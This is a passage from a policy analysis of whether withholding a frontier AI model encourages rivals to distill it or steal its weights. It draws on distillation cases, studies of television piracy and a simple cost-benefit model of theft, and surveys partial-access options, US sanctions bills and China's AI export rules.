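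The case more clearly supports the premise that withholding a model stops distillation. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic said that all the distillation campaigns it had caught since February targeted models on general sale, and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. The single case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model must therefore have involved Fable. Alibaba collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Z.AI turned to Opus 4.8 in June. Both companies would probably have distilled Opus anyway, but their behaviour fits the expectation that a company shut out of the best model will distil the best one on sale.

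The September report is less useful on state intrusion. It covers misuse of Anthropic's services up to August, so it wouldn't necessarily record an attempt to copy the weights from the company's network. It lists no state operation that used Mythos. Neither Anthropic nor the White House confirmed Semafor's report when it came out, and it remains one person's allegation.

### Why the case can't settle the matter

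To know whether withholding Mythos led to more attempts to steal it, we would have to know how many there would have been if Anthropic had sold it. Chinese intelligence services were presumably interested in Anthropic long before April. The closest comparison would be between Anthropic's own counts of serious attacks on its network before and after the announcement and the same counts from a developer that sold its best model. Even that would be imperfect, because spies also learned from the announcement that the model existed. The June ban is no better as a test, because it lasted less than three weeks, too short for a state to plan a break-in in response.

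China further complicates the comparison because Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, so China would have had no permitted access to Mythos even if everyone else could buy it. When Chinese officials complained in August that Anthropic was denying them access for normal purposes, they were objecting at least partly to this ban, which predated Mythos. By then Fable 5, which is better suited to normal purposes, was on sale in much of the world but still officially closed to China.

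Mythos was unusually capable as well as scarce. A model that could find thousands of serious flaws would have interested any intelligence service, whether or not it was on sale. The officials who feared it as a weapon had a reason to study it apart from losing access. The request in Singapore would be much better evidence that scarcity attracts rivals if Anthropic had withheld a mediocre model.

The lack of evidence of a break-in is weak evidence either way, because a successful spy would try to leave none. The Discord group probably had access for around two weeks before Anthropic found out, and its members had discussed it in a chat that reporters learned about. A professional intelligence service with a partner's login would have been more careful.

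The 2026 incidents involved use of the model, while the argument is mostly about theft of the weights. The representative in Singapore wanted access, the Discord group had it, and Semafor's source spoke of it. A state that gained access this way could have asked Mythos to find flaws in a particular program, which might have been all it wanted. But it would still have depended on Anthropic's computers. The Discord group lost access the day Anthropic discovered its route in, but nobody could so easily have cut off a thief who had copied the weights.

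## Would giving a rival some access reduce theft?

If closing access makes a model more attractive to steal, reopening access should make it less attractive. Outsiders can't easily test this on AI models, because spies keep their attempts secret. Television piracy is a rough substitute, because researchers have counted illegal downloads as networks removed programmes from online shops and added them to streaming sites.

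### When NBC left iTunes

In 2007 the American network NBC supplied about 40% of the video on iTunes, Apple's online shop. After a pricing dispute, Apple removed NBC's older programmes on 1 December. In *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010) tested whether people who could no longer buy the programmes would pirate them. They counted daily downloads through Mininova, then the most popular index of files on the BitTorrent file-sharing network, for two weeks before and after the removal.

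Piracy might have changed that December anyway, so they compared NBC with ABC, CBS and Fox, which stayed on iTunes. They estimated

$$\log(\text{downloads}_{it}) = \mu_i + \beta D_t + \gamma\,(N_i \times D_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where:

- $\mu_i$ is the usual popularity of episode $i$.
- $D_t$ is 1 on days after the removal and 0 before it, so $\beta$ is the change at every network.
- $N_i$ is 1 for NBC's episodes and 0 for the others, so $\gamma$ is the extra change at NBC.
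- $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

After the removal, piracy of NBC's programmes rose 11.4% relative to piracy of the other networks' programmes (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 19.4%). The two had moved in step until then, and the same weeks of 2008 showed no such rise, so the removal very probably caused it.

Illegal downloads rose by about 48,000 a day, roughly twice the 23,000 episodes a day that NBC had been selling on iTunes. Danaher and colleagues suggest that people have to learn how to pirate, and perhaps overcome their scruples, only once. After that, each extra download is almost free, so they download more than they used to buy. But the confidence interval runs from 13,500 to 77,400 downloads a day, so the rise may have been smaller than the lost sales.

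NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, and piracy of its programmes fell by 7.7% relative to the other networks. The start of the autumn season made the figures very noisy, so the true change could have been anywhere from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 12%. The NBC case is good evidence that closing access increases copying, but it provides almost no evidence about whether reopening access reverses the increase.

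ABC's move to Hulu, a free streaming site with advertisements, is a better test of opening access. On 6 July 2009, ABC added the latest five episodes of nine series. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age*, compared these series with 62 others whose availability on Hulu didn't change. Over the next four weeks, average illegal downloads fell by 41% for the nine series and 23% for the others. After allowing for differences between episodes, the fall was about 18% larger for the series ABC added.

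With only nine series, a difference that large would turn up 13% of the time even if Hulu had no effect. The evidence is slightly stronger over shorter periods, and there was almost no difference in the same weeks of 2008. Hulu probably reduced piracy, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Spies and television viewers

These studies show that some people will switch between lawful and unlawful sources of the same thing, but we can't infer from them how many states would. Viewers ran little risk of punishment and wanted the same file from either source, while a state that steals a model risks retaliation and gets far more than a customer does.

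The removal from iTunes had no visible effect on Amazon's sales of NBC DVDs. Viewers who wanted a replacement apparently chose the closest one, another download. For an AI company that loses access to one American model, the closest replacement is another American model, and stolen weights are a much more distant one. This is consistent with Alibaba and Z.AI distilling Claude Opus when they couldn't get Mythos.

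Another difference is that losing iTunes may have pushed some viewers to learn piracy for the first time, while a leading intelligence service learned to break into networks long ago. Closing access to a model might redirect the service's existing hackers toward stealing it, but restoring access wouldn't disband them.

### Four kinds of partial access

In the earlier example, a stolen model is worth 100 to the rival, whose next-best alternative is worth 50 when the developer withholds the model. Each theft attempt costs 3 and has a one in ten chance of success. Theft stops being worthwhile once the alternative is worth 70, so the developer would have to restore 20 of the 25 in value that the rival lost when access closed.

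The table applies this to four policies. The values of $S$ (the stolen model) and $A$ (the alternative) are guesses meant to illustrate how the policies differ.

| Policy | $S$ | $A$ | Gross gain from theft | Worth a cost of 3? | Rival's expected total, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share nothing | 100 | 50 | 5.0 | Yes | 52.0 |
| Supervised use | 100 | 55 | 4.5 | Yes | 56.5 |
| Sell a weakened version | 100 | 65 | 3.5 | Yes | 65.5 |
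| License distillation | 100 | 72 | 2.8 | No | 72.0 |
| Share software fixes | 75 | 50 | 2.5 | No | 50.0 |

Licensing distillation prevents the theft, but it leaves the rival with 72 for certain instead of an average of 52. A developer that mainly wants to stay ahead would do better to share nothing and accept the theft attempts. Since only one attempt in ten succeeds, the licence is worth granting only if a theft would do more than ten times as much harm as the licence.

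Of the options for giving a rival some access, offering a weakened version has the most evidence, because Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale about nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. A weakened version removes much of the motive to steal the original for companies that want help with programming or research, but it also gives distillers a model to distill. In July the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

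If the accusation is right, Moonshot got some of Fable's general skill but little of the hacking skill that Anthropic was trying to protect, since K3 lagged well behind the leading models at hacking. But K3 may be weak at hacking for other reasons, as DeepSeek's model was before Fable existed. A military hacking unit would still have nearly as much reason to steal Mythos, because Anthropic removed from Fable the hacking skill that the unit wanted.

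Waiting longer before the release would give less away but also do less to discourage theft, since a spy gains most from a model in the months before anyone can buy it.

Supervised use would be closer to what the Chinese think tank's representative asked for in Singapore. Anthropic could, for example, let vetted engineers from Chinese banks and hospitals check their software with Mythos while its own staff watched. China would get help with its defences and a chance to see what the model can do, which Lohn considered a motive for theft. But the banks would have to show their code to an American company, and the engineers could pass any flaws they found in widely used software to state hackers before anyone fixed them.

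Supervised access wouldn't satisfy a state that wants the weights for secret work. The Russian-linked hackers who used Claude as ordinary customers couldn't hide their work from Anthropic, and closer supervision would have given them even less privacy. An agency that wants to plan attacks, process intercepted messages or remove the safeguards gets almost nothing from supervised use, so its $A$ hardly changes.

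If the rival mostly wants to know what a model can do, the developer could publish test results instead of giving access. Toner lists test results among the things that companies could disclose to the right audience without damaging their competitiveness. She wants to inform the American government and public, and she suggests that results on hacking and weapons, which are probably the ones China would most like to see, go directly to the government.

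Of the four policies, only licensed distillation would give the rival a model to use in private. A Chinese company could pay to train its own model on the withheld model's answers, and the developer could limit the number of answers and refuse questions about hacking. Parts of this market already exist. CNAS notes that the routing company OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to models whose developers allow distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended "legitimate AI distillation" in July as vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

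But a licence for a Chinese competitor would go far beyond what Kratsios was defending, and the developer could never take back a model distilled under it. Since Chinese companies can distill one another's models, a single licence could end up benefiting a whole industry and the military units that use its products.

Sharing software fixes makes the stolen model less useful rather than improving the rival's alternative to stealing it. The fixes that Glasswing's members publish leave a thief with fewer flaws to exploit and give China less reason to want Mythos for defense. This is the only policy in the table that both discourages theft and lowers the rival's expected total, though that total doesn't include the value of the fixes to China's own security.

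Fixing flaws can only partly reduce the value of a stolen model. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, so anyone slow to install it is in more danger for a while. Maintainers can only repair the flaws they find, and a thief might use the model to find others. The thief could also still use the model for other purposes, such as research.

### Access as something to lose

Partial access may also deter theft by giving the rival something to lose. Suppose the developer sells the rival the weakened version, which is worth 15 to the rival, and threatens to end that access if it catches the rival stealing. If there is a one-in-ten chance that an attempt fails and the developer traces it to the rival, the threat adds 1.5 to the expected penalty. The return on the attempt falls from 0.5 to −1, so theft is no longer worthwhile.

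Giving a rival access reduces theft only if the developer can identify the thief and take the access away. Anthropic already bars Chinese-controlled companies, so it can't threaten to cut them off. It can close their grey-market accounts, but they open new ones within hours. A licensed student model doesn't help either, since it keeps working whatever its owner does next. The threat would be more effective against countries that depend on official access, but most of those are American allies that already have other reasons not to steal.

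### Would blocking distillation lead to more break-ins?

American policy is moving toward giving rivals less access. Developers are checking accounts more strictly and hiding their models' reasoning, and officials want to punish companies that get around these measures. If these efforts succeed, rivals will get less than they do now from models sold to the public.

Blocking distillation could increase the motive for theft even though the models remain on sale. Suppose a rival's alternative is worth 75 while it can distill a released model, and 65 once it can't. The gross gain from theft rises from 2.5 to 3.5, which is above the cost of 3. Blocking distillation also makes the model no harder to steal, because the weights stay on the clouds that serve customers. A developer that withholds a model can keep its weights off those clouds.

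Anthropic predicted the same effect in its August risk report but didn't measure it. Yoo and Lee's finding on export sanctions and cyberespionage is consistent with that prediction, but the relationship they found may not be causal.

CNAS treats distillation, industrial espionage and efforts to obtain more computing power as three ways for China to get around American chip controls. On that view, blocking one would make China rely more on the other two. But a company that could no longer distill Claude couldn't order a theft, and it would need its own chips to run stolen weights and generate training data.

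In January 2012 the American authorities shut down Megaupload, a file-storage site that they accused of hosting mostly pirated material. According to Danaher and colleagues, the closure raised revenue from digital films by 6% to 10%, so some of the site's users started buying films legally. But Chinese AI companies have no legal way to buy Claude. If they lost their current access, they would have to find better proxies, distill other models, pay experts to write training data or do more of their own research.

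Some people in China would welcome the last of these. After the United States barred foreigners from Fable and Mythos in June, a market analyst told Fortune (2026) that the ban was "a great move for China." Fortune suggested that it might vindicate the country's push for self-sufficiency. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). If China built one, it would have less reason to steal Mythos, but the United States would face a stronger rival.

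Toner raises the more immediate concern that people and money used to stop distillation can't also be used against other threats. For example, the staff involved might otherwise look for Chinese use of AI in cyberattacks. If some spies switched from distillation to break-ins at the same time, defenders would still be focused on distillation.

She therefore prefers measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence about attackers. She also wants the Justice Department to make clear that AI companies can cooperate on defence without breaking antitrust law. State employment law may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring their staff closely, and she wants Congress to consider removing that obstacle. Closer vetting would do little to stop distillation but a good deal to stop insiders, who are a greater threat if blocking distillation does increase the motive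 for theft.

### American bills and sanctions

Under the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee backed unanimously in April 2026, the government would name the companies behind distillation campaigns and would have to decide formally whether to put each one on the Entity List. This is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The bill would also authorise sanctions that freeze a company's assets in the United States.

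The bill had not become law by mid-November. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A separate bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the government's standards agency, develop guidance on countering distillation. One of that bill's sponsors argued that distillation rewards stealing over innovation, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

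The administration can impose sanctions without either bill. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft, Axios reported. Hansen was still calling for Entity List sanctions against the Chinese companies in November, which suggests the government hadn't yet carried out the threat.

The Entity List might not block much distillation. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't count answers from an API as controlled goods, so American companies might still be allowed to serve a listed customer. CNAS recommends that the president issue an emergency order banning such services directly. The order would first target the proxy operators and the supply of AI services to Chinese developers, and would freeze the developers' assets only if they continued.

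This gradual approach preserves some deterrence, because a company that still has something to lose has a reason to stop. Full sanctions would leave no further penalty to threaten. They would also further reduce the value of the company's lawful alternatives, which might encourage theft.

### China's limits on its own models

The same reasoning applies to a country that wants Chinese AI. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The report, carried by The Straits Times, cites three unnamed people. One of them said officials had also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under China's national security law. That would raise $L$, the expected penalty in the formula, for any insider who helped a foreign state.

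On 16 October, China published draft rules that would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not API access. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the commerce ministry describes the changes as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

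The rules wouldn't necessarily end open releases. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to publish models and license them abroad. China seems to want to choose which models leave the country, while its companies keep selling answers from the rest.

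The difference between downloading a model and using it through an API matters a great deal to a foreign intelligence agency. Nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download. If China stopped publishing its best models and sold API access instead, companies abroad could carry on much as before. But a government that had been running Chinese models in private would lose that private access, which an API can't replace.

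The United States would gain fairly little from stealing such a model for its general abilities, since its own models are better, though it might want to know what the model could do. A country without leading models would lose more. It could still buy answers from American or Chinese companies, but for secret work it would have to build a model, settle for an older downloadable one, or steal one.
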